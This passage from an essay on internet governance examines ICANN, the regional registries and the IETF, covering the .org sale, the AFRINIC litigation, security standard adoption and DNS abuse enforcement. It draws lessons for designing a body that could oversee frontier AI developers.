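Both refusals were probably right for a shared network. Russian providers could have switched to their own list of domain endings that still included .ru, and a 2019 law had already required them to prepare for something like this. The Russian army would hardly have been affected, but people abroad would have lost contact with Russian sites, including those of the war's opponents. Every other government would also have learned that its own domain ending depended on ICANN's opinion of its conduct. Governments that expected to lose their place on the common root would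 then have had a reason to build another one in advance.

Neutrality of this kind would be a serious defect in a body meant to stop a dangerous developer. Stopping those who refuse is the one task of the five that always means taking something away from somebody. ICANN is willing to do that when a registrar breaks its contract, so a safety body could in principle be neutral between countries and still be strict about conduct. But a government may own or protect the developer, and it would then see the loss of chips as an attack and an assessment of the model's danger as a political judgment.

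Others made the decisions that ICANN and the RIPE NCC had declined to make. The European Union banned the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik, and internet providers in its member states had to block them. Cogent and Lumen, two large American carriers, stopped carrying traffic for Russian networks. The RIPE NCC has to follow European sanctions because it is in the Netherlands. The Dutch authorities regard address registrations as economic resources, so the RIPE NCC freezes the registrations of members under sanctions. Those members can keep using their addresses but can't transfer them or get more.

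In March 2022, a group of engineers, researchers and politicians proposed, as a middle course, a new multistakeholder body that would consider requests for sanctions and publish lists of addresses and domains, such as those of military and propaganda agencies. Each network would choose whether to block them. This would be more precise than cutting off a whole country, but it would work only if most networks agreed, and a developer of dangerous AI might need only one unwilling network to stay connected.

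The pressure on neutrality has grown since then. The law professor Joanna Kulesza, in CircleID's *Internet Governance in 2026*, argues that governments increasingly make rules for the internet through security policy, criminal law and alliances, while the multistakeholder bodies continue to operate but with less influence. She recommends that these bodies redefine neutrality as following fair and transparent procedures rather than staying out of disputes. That definition would suit an AI body better, because the body could impose penalties and still be neutral.

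### The attempt to sell .org

An owner can also change a body's purpose. On 13 November 2019, the Internet Society announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that operates .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. The registry's surplus paid for most of the Society's work, and the Society's trustees argued that an investment fund would provide safer income than domain name sales.

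The trustees had negotiated in confidence, so the charities and other groups using the roughly ten million .org names learned of the deal from the announcement. ICANN had removed the limit on .org price increases less than five months earlier, and Ethos had links to former ICANN executives. Critics expected higher prices and feared that a profit-seeking owner would give in more easily to demands to take websites down. Ethos offered to limit price increases for several years and to create a council with some power over policies on censorship and personal data.

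The .org contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN asked for more information and postponed its decision several times. In January 2020, California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, whose office supervises Californian non-profits such as ICANN, demanded documents from it. On 15 April, he wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the sale, and criticised the secrecy around Ethos and the debt the deal would create. He said he would take whatever action was necessary to protect the non-profit community.

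The Board refused consent on 30 April. It cited the change from a public-interest owner to one that served investors, the $360 million of debt that the registry would have to repay, and doubts about Ethos's proposed council. It also discussed the attorney general's letter. The cited reasons are enough on their own to explain the refusal, and thousands of .org users had made similar points. But the Board had considered the sale for five months without rejecting it, and refused only 15 days after the attorney general, who had power over ICANN, told it to. The letter probably made a difference, although nobody can know how the Board would have voted without it.

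A contract and a state official stopped the one attempt by an owner to turn a public-interest internet body into a business. Openness had not prevented the attempt. The founders of a new AI body could similarly require consent for a sale, but they should not assume that its trustees will always put its mission first. They would also have to choose carefully where to base it, because the officials and courts there would have power over it whether or not its charter mentioned them.

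### One company against AFRINIC

AFRINIC, the regional registry for Africa and the Indian Ocean, is a company in Mauritius with about 2,600 members. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* reports that between 2013 and 2016 it issued 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. These addresses, of the older, scarce type, would be worth nearly $190 million at $30 each, a rough market price in recent years.

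AFRINIC's board decided in 2021 to take the addresses back. According to MyBroadband's *Rescue mission for Africa's Internet registry*, the board did so because Cloud Innovation had not described itself as an address broker when it applied and had not used the addresses as its application said it would. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* reports that the American registry found most of the addresses in use outside Africa. Cloud Innovation disputes AFRINIC's account and has asked the courts to stop AFRINIC from reclaiming them.

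The company obtained an order that blocked the recovery of the addresses. It also sued for damages and persuaded a judge to freeze AFRINIC's bank account before AFRINIC had given its side. The courts took nearly three months to hear AFRINIC and lift the freeze, and during that time AFRINIC was not sure it could pay its staff. More lawsuits followed. AFRINIC was an easy target because it already had problems with corruption and weak management. By 2022 it no longer had a working board, and in 2023 the Supreme Court of Mauritius put it under a receiver, an outsider appointed to run AFRINIC and organise elections.

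The receiver arranged a board election for June 2025. ICANN publicly questioned whether it would be fair, and on 18 June asked the court to replace the nominations committee, two of whose members had earlier supported Cloud Innovation's claim to a special class of membership. The judge dismissed the application the next day. The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil?* (2025) reports that she ruled ICANN had no legal right to bring the case and said it was not acting reasonably. The paper called ICANN's intervention an over-reach. ICANN's general counsel nevertheless claimed victory, because the receiver had to tell members that Cloud Innovation's listing in the special class was a mistake.

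Officials then suspended the election and later annulled it after allegations that people had cast proxy votes for members without their knowledge, according to Head Topics' *ICANN Joins Legal Action to Protect AFRINIC's Role*. ICANN had already been worried about the election, but because of the nominations committee rather than proxy votes.

In July, Cloud Innovation asked the court to dissolve AFRINIC, which it said was the only way to protect the networks that relied on the registry. The Mauritian prime minister then made AFRINIC a "declared company", which began an official investigation and temporarily suspended the lawsuits. Cloud Innovation challenged the designation, and the judge chosen to lead the investigation gave up the role in August, according to allAfrica's *La «Number Resource Organization» met en garde après les élections*. Members finally elected a board on 12 September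 2025.

On 8 October 2025, the receiver applied to end the receivership, according to a joint statement by the new board and the receiver that AFRINIC circulated. He was still acting in November 2026. Nkosi (2026), in *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*, reports that a public register had again listed Cloud Innovation as a full member since 9 October and that the receiver demanded the entry's removal. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 requiring officials to add it, while AFRINIC relies on the judge's remark eight days later that the company was only a "resource member", one that holds addresses. The distinction matters because full members under company law may be able to appoint directors.

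The request to dissolve AFRINIC is also still open. CircleID's article cites an unnamed judge for the expectation that the court will take it up in February 2027, but no published order fixes the date. On 14 May 2026, the court allowed ICANN to take part in this case, according to CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived*. ICANN says it wants to explain that the addresses AFRINIC manages are not AFRINIC's property and so cannot be shared out if the company closes. AFRINIC (2026) reported that the court issued an interim order the same day against Cloud Innovation over claims that judges had approved the leasing of its addresses.

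AFRINIC is recovering in other ways. In *Who manages the infrastructure powering Africa's digital future?*, Otieno (2026) writes that a new chief executive will start on 1 January 2027 and that the registry is completing its return to self-government. She is AFRINIC's public relations manager, but ITWeb's *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town* also describes a working policy meeting in November 2026.

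AFRINIC had the formal power to revoke a member's registration for breaking its agreement. When it tried to do this to Cloud Innovation, the company had more money at stake than AFRINIC had in total, and it still held the addresses five years later. Courts in Mauritius decided who could run the registry for all of Africa, and ICANN needed their permission to be heard in the litigation. A frontier developer would be far richer than Cloud Innovation and could use the same methods against a private safety body, such as having its money frozen, challenging its elections and seeking its dissolution.

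African networks mostly kept running because existing records stayed in place, but new and growing networks had to wait. Years of litigation involving an AI safety body would do much more damage if developers could keep releasing models in the meantime. The body's founders could reduce the risk with a large legal reserve and immunity from lawsuits in its host country. Governments often give treaty organisations such immunity, but a private company normally has to ask for special legislation.

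### New rules for a registry that fails

When the AFRINIC crisis began, the only global rules on recognising registries dated from 2001. They explained how to set up a new registry but had no procedure for removing a failing one. The regional registries and ICANN have been working on new rules to replace them through the Number Resource Organization (NRO).

The NRO's draft *RIR Governance Document Version 2* (2025) lets another registry, ICANN or a group of members propose that a registry lose its status. The group must include a quarter of the members or 2,000 of them, whichever is fewer. The other four registries consider the proposal separately, and all four must support it before ICANN can make the final decision. ICANN can also order an audit of a registry.

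The drafters set these thresholds high on purpose. After comments on the draft, the NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Status Report Q2 2026* (2026) kept the 25% requirement for members, described removal as a last resort and suggested that a petition without enough support could still persuade ICANN or the other registries to act. This caution is reasonable when a mistaken removal could confuse a whole continent's records. The same rule would be dangerous in a body that had to withdraw recognition from a corrupt safety inspector, because one friendly inspector could protect the corrupt one.

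A third version followed in July 2026. According to the NRO's *Recommended Draft RIR Governance Document, Rationale Report, and Next Steps*, it adds or clarifies provisions on plans to rehabilitate a registry and on a temporary emergency operator, which could keep services running if a registry could not. The NRO's *RIR Governance Document Version 2 Update* (2026) sets out the drafters' plan, as of March, to begin the approval process in the last quarter of 2026. So the rules for a crisis that began in 2021 were still in draft five years later. Even after they take effect, a judge could forbid a registry to hand its records to the emergency operator, and the registry would probably have to obey.

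### Does winning a review bring a remedy?

In *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*, published on CircleID, Sophia Bekele argues that claimants who win against ICANN under the Independent Review Process still leave without a meaningful remedy. She has a personal stake, since her organisation, DotConnectAfrica, was the claimant in the .africa case.

DotConnectAfrica and a South African registry both applied for .africa in 2012. The African Union supported the South African registry, and ICANN's governmental committee advised the Board to reject DotConnectAfrica's application, which it did in 2013. In July 2015, a review panel decided that ICANN had broken its articles and bylaws, mainly because the Board had accepted the governments' advice without looking into whether the committee had treated the applicant fairly. The panel recommended that ICANN resume processing the application and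 made ICANN pay the costs of the review.

ICANN resumed its evaluation of DotConnectAfrica's application, and the application failed. Applicants for a continent's name needed the support of at least 60% of its governments, and DotConnectAfrica relied on an old letter from the African Union Commission, which had withdrawn its support in 2010. ICANN therefore argues that it did exactly what the panel recommended by evaluating DotConnectAfrica fairly, under the same rules as other applicants. The South African registry received .africa in 2017.

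DotConnectAfrica also sued in California. It lost without a full trial on its main claims because it had told the review panel that it could not go to court, and the judges held that it could not later claim the opposite. Bekele objects that the statement was truthful when her lawyers made it, since ICANN required every applicant to give up the right to sue. She also alleges that documents from the lawsuit show misconduct by ICANN's staff. ICANN denied wrongdoing, and no court ruled on her allegation.

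Amazon had more success with .amazon, which it applied for in 2012. Brazil, Peru and other countries of the Amazon region objected, the governmental committee advised against the application, and the Board rejected it in 2014. A review panel ruled in July 2017 that the Board should have checked for itself whether the governments had a good public-policy reason to object. ICANN then spent nearly two years encouraging the company and the eight Amazon countries to reach an agreement. When they did not, the Board let the application proceed in May 2019, and Amazon got the domain in 2020.

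Amazon won the domain it had asked for against the wishes of eight governments, though Bekele counts the .amazon case among the system's failures because of the long delay and the politics involved. The company behind .xxx, a domain for pornography, had earlier won despite government opposition too. Its application was rejected after the US government and others objected, but it won a review in 2010, and the Board approved the domain the next year.

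Others who won against ICANN got less. According to Bekele, ICANN had to pay Dot Registry $235,000 but never gave it the domains it had applied for, .inc, .llc and .llp. The registrar Namecheap showed that ICANN had not been transparent enough when it removed price limits from contracts, including the one for .org, but ICANN left the contracts unchanged.

Bekele is right that a claimant can win and gain nothing of practical value, but she overstates how often the system is at fault. In these cases the panels usually sent the decision back to the Board instead of awarding the domain. Fair reconsideration helped Amazon, whose application had no other serious obstacle, but not DotConnectAfrica, which lacked the required support.

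The reviews held ICANN accountable for its conduct, sometimes after it had sided with governments, but they took years. An unused domain name can still be assigned after such a delay, but a person harmed because an AI body had wrongly approved a model would gain little from a ruling that the body should reconsider.

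## How fast security measures and rules have spread

A security standard offers no protection until people adopt it, so one way to judge the internet bodies is by how many people use the measures they promote and how long adoption took. ICANN's binding rules can also be judged on whether they reduce the harm they target, which is a harder test.

### Four standards and their users

HTTPS encrypts traffic between a browser and a website and lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The IETF designed IPv6, the newer type of internet address, because the older type was running out. IPv6 is a good example of a change that nearly everyone agreed was necessary but no one was required to make, though it is not mainly a security measure. DNSSEC protects answers to domain name lookups against forgery. RPKI, the regional registries' certificate system, helps networks reject false routing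 announcements.

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) compared the four technologies and found that each worked long before most people used it. Slashdot's *DNS Security is Important But DNSSEC May Be a Failed Experiment* gives a figure for HTTPS from Internet Society data. The DNSSEC figures in the table come from Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, whom Ramil Mastiyev cites in CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story*.

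| Measure | Year of standard | Share | What the share counts | Who counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 2000 | 96% | The 1,000 most popular websites, 2025 | Internet Society |
| IPv6 | 1998 | About 50% | Google's users, October 2026 | Google |
| DNSSEC, signing | 2005 | 7% | Domain names, 2025 | Jantzen and Thomassen |
| DNSSEC, checking | 2005 | 36% | Users whose resolvers check signatures, 2025 | Jantzen and Thomassen |
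| RPKI | 2012 | About 50% | Announced routes with a signed record | NIST, the US standards agency, among others |

The two DNSSEC figures differ so much because different people decide whether to check signatures and whether to sign domains. An internet provider can turn on checking for millions of customers at once, sometimes just by sending their queries to a public resolver that already does it. Signing takes a separate decision for each domain name.

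DNSSEC protects a lookup from forgery only if the domain name's owner has signed the name and the user's resolver checks the signature. If people looked up all names equally often, DNSSEC would protect about 2.5% of lookups (7% of 36%). The real share could be well above or below that, because most lookups are for a small number of popular names.

Even the 7% figure is less reliable than it looks. CircleID (2023) reports that Google's chatbot Bard confidently put the share of signed names at 40%, although reports for individual domain endings ranged from 0% to 60% and nobody had a reliable way to combine them. Slashdot's comparison of 96% for HTTPS with 34% for DNSSEC is also unfair. The HTTPS figure covers the biggest websites, which have security staff, while the DNSSEC figure is probably the share of users whose resolvers check signatures.

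### Why uptake lagged

According to Bucknall and colleagues, half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version of HTTP by default in 2017, seventeen years after HTTPS was standardized. HTTPS was expensive and awkward for small websites, because the owner had to buy a certificate and install it, which even experts found difficult. Owners who didn't adopt it lost almost nothing, since the data an eavesdropper could read belonged to their visitors. The main exception was sites that took card payments, because the card industry required encryption.

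The first networks to adopt IPv6 faced the highest costs because a device with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address. These networks had to run both systems and gained little until others followed. Many networks found it cheaper to share one IPv4 address among many customers.

DNSSEC has a similar problem, since signing records and checking signatures are each useless without the other. The network effects that keep operators on ICANN's root zone make it harder for the IETF to spread DNSSEC, because most people already used DNS without it.

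Signing a domain with DNSSEC also creates continuing work. An owner who replaces the main key has to update its fingerprint at the level above, usually through a registrar, and a mistake can make the site unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. Mastiyev thinks this burden explains low uptake better than DNSSEC's poor reputation does. He tested 905 domains in twelve sectors and found signatures on 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate, 20.4% of the largest cloud companies' domains and 2.9% of sports brands' domains. The cloud companies have highly skilled engineers, so lack of skill can't fully explain the low uptake.

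His samples are small, however. Nine of the sectors averaged about 66 domains each, so the gap between governments and cloud companies may be only about nine domains. He also compares well-known organisations with a 7% average that includes millions of barely used domains, which makes most of his sectors look better than they are.

In all four cases the old version kept working. By contrast, the managers of the Arpanet, the US Defense Department network from which the internet grew, permanently disabled its older protocol on 1 January 1983. Everyone on the network then had to use TCP/IP, the protocols that still carry internet traffic, only sixteen months after their specifications came out. But the Arpanet was small and had one owner who could set a deadline.

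### What sped it up

HTTPS spread quickly once Let's Encrypt, a non-profit, began issuing free certificates automatically and browsers started warning users about unencrypted sites. The US government also required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

The IETF wrote the HTTPS standard and later standardised the method that Let's Encrypt uses to issue certificates, but it could not order anyone to adopt either. The few companies that make the browsers most people use can come close to forcing a change, because a website owner can ignore an IETF document for years but not a browser warning that most visitors see.

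DNSSEC has had no equivalent push, partly because users cannot see whether it is on. Contracts and discounts have helped in some cases. ICANN's contracts require registries to sign new domain endings and registrars to pass on keys for customers who want to sign their names, but signing is optional for customers and most don't do it. The Dutch and Swedish registries gave registrars a discount for each signed name, and their endings have some of the highest shares of signed names.

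Automation might do more to spread DNSSEC. Registries for several country codes, including Switzerland's .ch and Sweden's .se, already detect a new key and update the fingerprint themselves. Registries for generic endings such as .com need ICANN's approval to do the same. Mastiyev reports that the IETF has now published guidance that could remove obstacles to this. He considers ICANN's caution reasonable because .com has 159.4 million names, or 42% of the world's total, so an error there would affect far more people than one in .ch. Still, ICANN has promoted DNSSEC for many years, and its approval process is now one of the obstacles to its adoption.

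### Domain name abuse as a test of binding rules

ICANN's rules on domain name abuse are a better test of how well it enforces rules than DNSSEC's slow spread, which is weak evidence because nobody has to sign a domain name. ICANN's contracts define such abuse as phishing, malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), pharming (secretly redirecting users to a false site) and spam that delivers any of these.

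Since 5 April 2024, ICANN's contracts have required registries and registrars to act against abuse, not just investigate reports of it. The NCSG, ICANN's group for non-commercial users, quotes the key clause, which requires a registrar with "actionable evidence" of abuse to promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop or disrupt it.

ICANN began to enforce the requirement on the day it took effect. According to ICANN's *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026), its staff opened 463 investigations in the first 20 months, issued four formal notices of breach and got companies to deal with more than 22,000 malicious domains. One notice led a registry to build new systems, which caught over 450,000 malicious names within a few months. *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, published by the registrar NiceNIC, gives ICANN's two-year totals as nearly 530 investigations and more than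 25,000 domains.

There is also some evidence that companies became more responsive. SIDN, the Dutch registry, reports in *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect* that the share of abuse reports that led to successful action rose from 84% to 94% by the end of 2024.

The pace of investigations fell, however. ICANN reported opening 192 in the first six months, or 32 a month. Over the next 14 months, the average was about 19 a month. Meanwhile, ICANN reported that monthly abuse complaints about registrars rose from 600 in May 2025 to 4,376 in April 2026. More complaints do not necessarily mean more abuse. ICANN's staff say that most of the complaints give them nothing to act on, and that one group complained to ICANN on the same day it reported hundreds of domains to registrars, before the registrars had time to respond. Staff still have to read these complaints, which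 slows their work on the valid ones.

Outside measurements suggest a much larger problem. Interisle, a consulting firm, studied generic domain names registered in 2025. According to MacFie (2026), it counted nearly 85 million new names, of which security companies had blocklisted more than 8.4 million, or about 10%, by May 2026. The study also projected that malicious buyers registered about 16.8 million names, or 20%. Aaron, who co-wrote the study, defends it and this projection in *What the i2Coalition Article Misses About DNS Abuse*.

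Christian Dawson, who runs a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, objects to judging registrars by these figures. In CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse*, he says that Interisle counted scams and unclassified listings that fall outside ICANN's definition. He also argues that a blocklist entry is not enough evidence to suspend a name. An email provider that wrongly blocks a domain can quickly unblock it, but a suspension takes down every website and mailbox that uses the name. Some businesses also let thousands of unrelated customers use addresses under one domain, so suspending it to stop a single criminal would harm all the others.

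Aaron replies that the study often excluded legitimate domains that criminals had hijacked, and that 85% to 90% of the names listed for phishing appear to have been malicious from the start. He also cites FUNNULL as an example of what ICANN's definition leaves out. The US government has sanctioned the company for supporting online investment scams. Aaron estimates that it registered perhaps a million names in 2025, and it continues to register more.

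Dawson is right that Interisle's total cannot measure whether registrars obey their contracts, though his members would also benefit from a narrow definition. The total is still useful as a rough measure of harm. Even if only a quarter of the blocklisted names met ICANN's definition, that would be about two million names registered in one year, while ICANN's investigations dealt directly with 25,000 in two years. The comparison shows how little ICANN's own enforcement can cover. It doesn't show that the rule failed, because registrars suspend many other names without ICANN's involvement.

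The rule's main weakness is probably that it applies only after someone has evidence of abuse. Criminals can use a domain name for a few days, lose it and buy another, and the registrar keeps the fee each time. Aaron points out that some registrars grew without attracting much abuse, so sellers could prevent more of it. If an AI governance body required developers only to respond to reports of misuse, its rule would have the same weakness, and a single misuse might be catastrophic.

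ICANN has started to look for violations that complaints and audits miss, under its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026), which it presented in April 2026. That month it also sent termination notices, its strongest penalty, to eleven registrars that had not fixed earlier breaches, according to its *Contractual Compliance Report* (2026).

### How long ICANN takes to make a rule

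The abuse rules took years to write. *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a briefing by ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, records that the committee saw broad support for concrete steps in October 2020. The contract amendments took effect three and a half years later, and the governments regarded them as only a first step. In October 2022, a small team of Council members recommended a narrow policy on malicious registrations. The Council requested the required issue report in August 2025 and adopted a charter for the work in January 2026.

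After that, work went much faster on the proposed policy, which would require a registrar that finds an abusive domain to check the same customer's other domains. *ICANN85* (2026), by CENTR, an association of country-code registries, described the expected pace as "light speed". The working group planned an initial report by February 2027 and published it about six months early, on 18 August 2026, with eight preliminary recommendations (listed in GNSO, 2026). The public then had 40 days to comment, and the group was due to start reviewing the comments in October (CADE, *ICANN opens public comment on DNS abuse mitigation proposals*). The policy would still need a final report and votes by the Council and the Board, and registrars would then need time to change their systems.

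ICANN's handling of domain registration data shows both how fast and how slow it can be. For many years, anyone could look up the name, address, email and phone number of a domain's owner in a public database called WHOIS. In April 2016, the European Union adopted a privacy law that made much of this unlawful and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. ICANN's Board imposed a temporary policy on 17 May 2018, eight days before the deadline, which let registrars hide most personal details without breaking their contracts.

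The Board has used its emergency power to bind the whole industry at once. But it was responding to a legal danger whose date everyone had known for two years, and the rule protected registrars from large fines. The episode is much weaker evidence that the Board would impose an emergency rule that cost registrars money.

ICANN used its expedited process to replace the emergency rule before the rule's one-year limit ran out, and the Board approved most of the recommendations in May 2019. Turning them into contract obligations took another six years, during which registrars largely continued under the emergency rule's terms. The permanent Registration Data Policy came into force on 21 August 2025, more than seven years after the emergency rule.

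It did not settle how police and researchers should get access to the hidden data. Webhosting.today's *ICANN Meets June 8* (2026) forecast two more years of the existing arrangement. Compliance with the new policy was also uneven at first. Between September 2025 and January 2026, ICANN investigated 24 complaints about requests for hidden data. In 21 of these cases, its staff could not find the instructions for requesters that companies must link from their home pages, and had to ask about them.

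New domain endings took even longer. ICANN accepted applications in 2012 and not again until 2026, when it received more than 1,600, according to CircleID. In between, a working group spent about five years on revised rules, the Board took another two to approve most of them, and ICANN spent three more putting them into practice. The wait frustrated applicants but harmed few other people, and some of the time went to fixing problems from the first round.

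Governments would not necessarily have avoided these delays. In the 1980s, the International Organization for Standardization and the UN's telecommunications agency developed a rival to TCP/IP through national delegations, with support from the European Community and large manufacturers. They tried to complete the specifications before anyone had working software, and the result was so complicated that products from different makers had trouble communicating. Bucknall and colleagues note that by the early 1990s, many of the committees were using email over TCP/IP to coordinate work on its intended replacement. The IETF's open method won because it produced usable standards sooner.

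### Rules and AI on the same calendar

AI systems have changed much faster than any of these rules. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%, which hardly affects the trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) put the doubling time at about four months, using METR's stricter measure of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

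At that rate, the length of task would more than triple in the seven months that ICANN's unusually fast working group took to get from its charter to its initial report. The registration data policy took much longer. The Board adopted the temporary version in May 2018, before OpenAI had released its first GPT model, and the permanent version took effect two weeks after the release of GPT-5.

AI products can also spread faster than the internet did. The Model Context Protocol, a format that connects AI agents to outside tools, had more than 70,000 potential servers about 15 months after its launch, according to Bucknall and colleagues, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. The protocol had the advantage of an internet that already existed. Still, rule-makers would have little time to act before people came to depend on such a product,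 and it would be hard to change after that.

METR's measure is based mostly on software tasks, so a doubling does not mean that the risk has doubled. A well-written rule also need not change with every model. For example, the rule "No release before independent testers have checked whether the model helps people make a virus" could apply to future models. The test would need frequent updates, however, and ICANN's procedures would be far too slow for them. A new body could let technical staff update the tests and reserve the full process for changes to the rule.

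AI is already straining ICANN's rules. Webhosting.today notes that anyone can now use AI tools to produce convincing phishing sites and automate registrations across thousands of accounts, whereas ICANN designed its contracts for abuse carried out at human speed.

### Optional upgrades and mortal dangers

These delays are weaker evidence about existential risk than they may seem, because people often had good reasons not to hurry. For example, even without DNSSEC, a browser that uses HTTPS will usually warn users if a forged address leads to a fake bank. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) observes that when a technology remains partly adopted for long enough, much of the original reason for it can cease to apply. A domain owner may be right that signing is not worth the trouble, which nobody could say of a safeguard against extinction.

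Vendors moved quickly to patch the 2008 domain name flaw when an attack seemed imminent. People who are slow to adopt an optional upgrade might therefore still act quickly against a danger they all believed could kill them.

Serious warnings have not always led people to adopt security measures quickly. In November 1988, a worm released by the student Robert Morris disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those on the internet. Around the same time, the researcher Steve Bellovin published a list of serious flaws in the TCP/IP protocols. Later worms and viruses cost billions of dollars, but most websites still went without encryption for years. People knew the internet was insecure, but each could reasonably expect the next attack to hit someone else.

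An existential risk removes that excuse only for people who believe the risk is real. Developers who doubt it would see a costly safety rule much as website owners saw HTTPS in 2005, as an expense that mainly benefits others. The record of optional upgrades is therefore most relevant to the years before a danger becomes obvious, which is when an AI safeguard would have to be in place.

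## What participants and practitioners say

A body with little power to compel anyone relies on people choosing to follow its rules, so it matters whether people trust the body and who does most of its work. Researchers have measured both, and veterans of internet governance have debated whether their experience is useful for AI.

### Who trusts ICANN

In *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN*, the political scientists Jongen and Scholte (2021) report on interviews with 529 people in 2018 and 2019. They spoke to all 30 people who had recently served on ICANN's Board, 132 staff members and 305 participants in its policy work, whom they had picked at random. The other 62 worked on internet governance outside ICANN. The interviewers asked how much confidence people had in "the current workings of ICANN overall", on a scale from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high).

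People trusted ICANN more the closer they were to its centre. On a scale where 2 means moderate confidence and 3 means high, staff averaged 3.11, Board members 3.00, policy participants 2.45 and outsiders 2.18.

Jongen and Scholte found that insiders from most of Asia were the most confident, with an average of 2.83, followed by those from sub-Saharan Africa (2.72), Latin America (2.69), North America (2.51) and Europe (2.42). They had expected Europeans and North Americans to be the most confident, because people from those regions dominate ICANN's meetings. Russia and Central Asia had the lowest average, 2.05, but few people from there took part. Confidence differed little by sector, averaging 2.58 among government participants, 2.45 among the domain name companies that ICANN regulates, and 2.39 among civil society.

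These figures are probably somewhat too favorable to ICANN. The sample of participants would not have included people who gave up on ICANN years ago, and only 41% of invited participants agreed to an interview. ICANN also spends a lot on bringing in people from under-represented regions, which may help explain their high scores.

A companion survey of 860 leaders in politics, business, the media, research and civil society supports this suspicion. It covered six countries and a group of international organisations, and asked leaders to rate institutions from 0 to 3. Leaders in the Philippines and South Africa, whom ICANN had not courted, gave it average scores of only 1.27 and 1.29, while American leaders gave it 1.93. ICANN's overall average was 1.70, fifth of fourteen global institutions, just ahead of the World Bank and well behind the World Health Organization. But half the leaders had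 no opinion or didn't answer. The researchers did not survey the general public, because so few people have heard of ICANN.

ICANN can manage with this narrow base of support because it requires almost nothing of the public. An AI body that ordered a company to withdraw a popular model would need support from many people who had never attended its meetings.

The interviews also predate two of the worst episodes in the bodies' history. They ended in July 2019, four months before the Internet Society announced the sale of .org and about two years before AFRINIC's legal crisis began.

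*Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN* links insiders' confidence in ICANN to many features of its purpose, procedures and performance, though these do not fully explain it. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, found no relationship between how unequal participants thought ICANN was and how legitimate they considered it. They concluded that insiders may sympathise with calls for greater equality but are unlikely to make it a priority. The high scores from poorer regions therefore do not show that power at ICANN is evenly shared.

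### Who writes the standards

The IETF counted 8,590 participants in 2025, of whom 3,112 wrote at least one draft. Anyone can join, but in its survey that year 53% of respondents came from business, 22% from academia, 9% from civil society and 8% from government. About 77% were from Europe or North America, and 81% were men.

A fairly small group does much of the IETF's work. *The Web We Weave* (Khare, Karan and colleagues, 2022) maps who replied to whom in about a million messages on the IETF's public mailing lists from 2000 to 2019. It counts people as influential if they were often on the shortest chain of contacts between two others. The most influential tenth sent about 44% of the messages and wrote between 32% and 42% of each year's drafts in the 2010s.

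Working groups adopt only about a fifth of drafts, and about three-quarters of those are eventually published, so the figure is not a share of finished standards.

Draft authors are also concentrated at a few employers. Khare and colleagues ranked authors by their position in the co-author network. Of the 915 people in the top fifth for 2015 to 2019, 253 worked for four equipment makers: Cisco, Huawei, Ericsson and Juniper.

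Working groups were more likely to adopt a draft if one of its authors was influential or worked for Cisco or AT&T. This might be because large companies have captured the process or because experienced engineers write better drafts, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. Influence was far from decisive. Given one adopted draft and one rejected draft, a statistical model that used everything the researchers knew about the authors would identify the adopted one about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

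The IETF has become less dependent on its most influential people. In the early 2000s, losing the top 5% would have cut the largest connected group of participants by more than half. By the late 2010s, a cut that large would have required losing about 15%.

But the IETF's community has also been shrinking. In *Two Decades of IETF Affiliations*, Zhang, McQuistin and colleagues (2025) found that the number of individuals taking part fell between 2001 and 2023, while activity stayed about as concentrated among organisations. Sodestream's *How Well Woven is the Web?* (2026), which also covers the consortium that writes web standards, describes a shrinking community that is producing fewer documents. Some of those who stay away may feel unwelcome. Bucknall and colleagues cite critics who say that the IETF's confrontational manner keeps non-profit groups out.

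A core of corporate engineers is tolerable in internet standards work because Cisco and Huawei compete with each other, and a company that dislikes a standard can ignore it. An AI safety body would probably have a similar core, because many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to write good tests are employed by the companies that make them. They would be writing rules meant to restrain their own employers.

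### Why trust is not the same as restraint

Jongen and Scholte also asked their interviewees about other institutions. The table shows the average confidence of ICANN insiders and outsiders in each institution, on the same scale from 0 to 4. The International Telecommunication Union is the UN's telecommunications agency.

| Institution | ICANN insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | 3.14 | 2.80 |
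| Regional registries | 2.99 | 2.28 |
| ICANN | 2.54 | 2.18 |
| Internet Governance Forum | 2.02 | 2.52 |
| Own national government | 1.96 | 1.58 |
| International Telecommunication Union | 1.50 | 1.71 |

Both groups had the most confidence in the IETF, which has no enforcement powers, and ranked national governments, which can fine companies and imprison people, near the bottom. The IETF has earned some of this trust through decades of good engineering. But it is also easy to trust a body that can't force burdensome decisions on you, and the survey can't be used to determine how much each reason contributes to the IETF's score.

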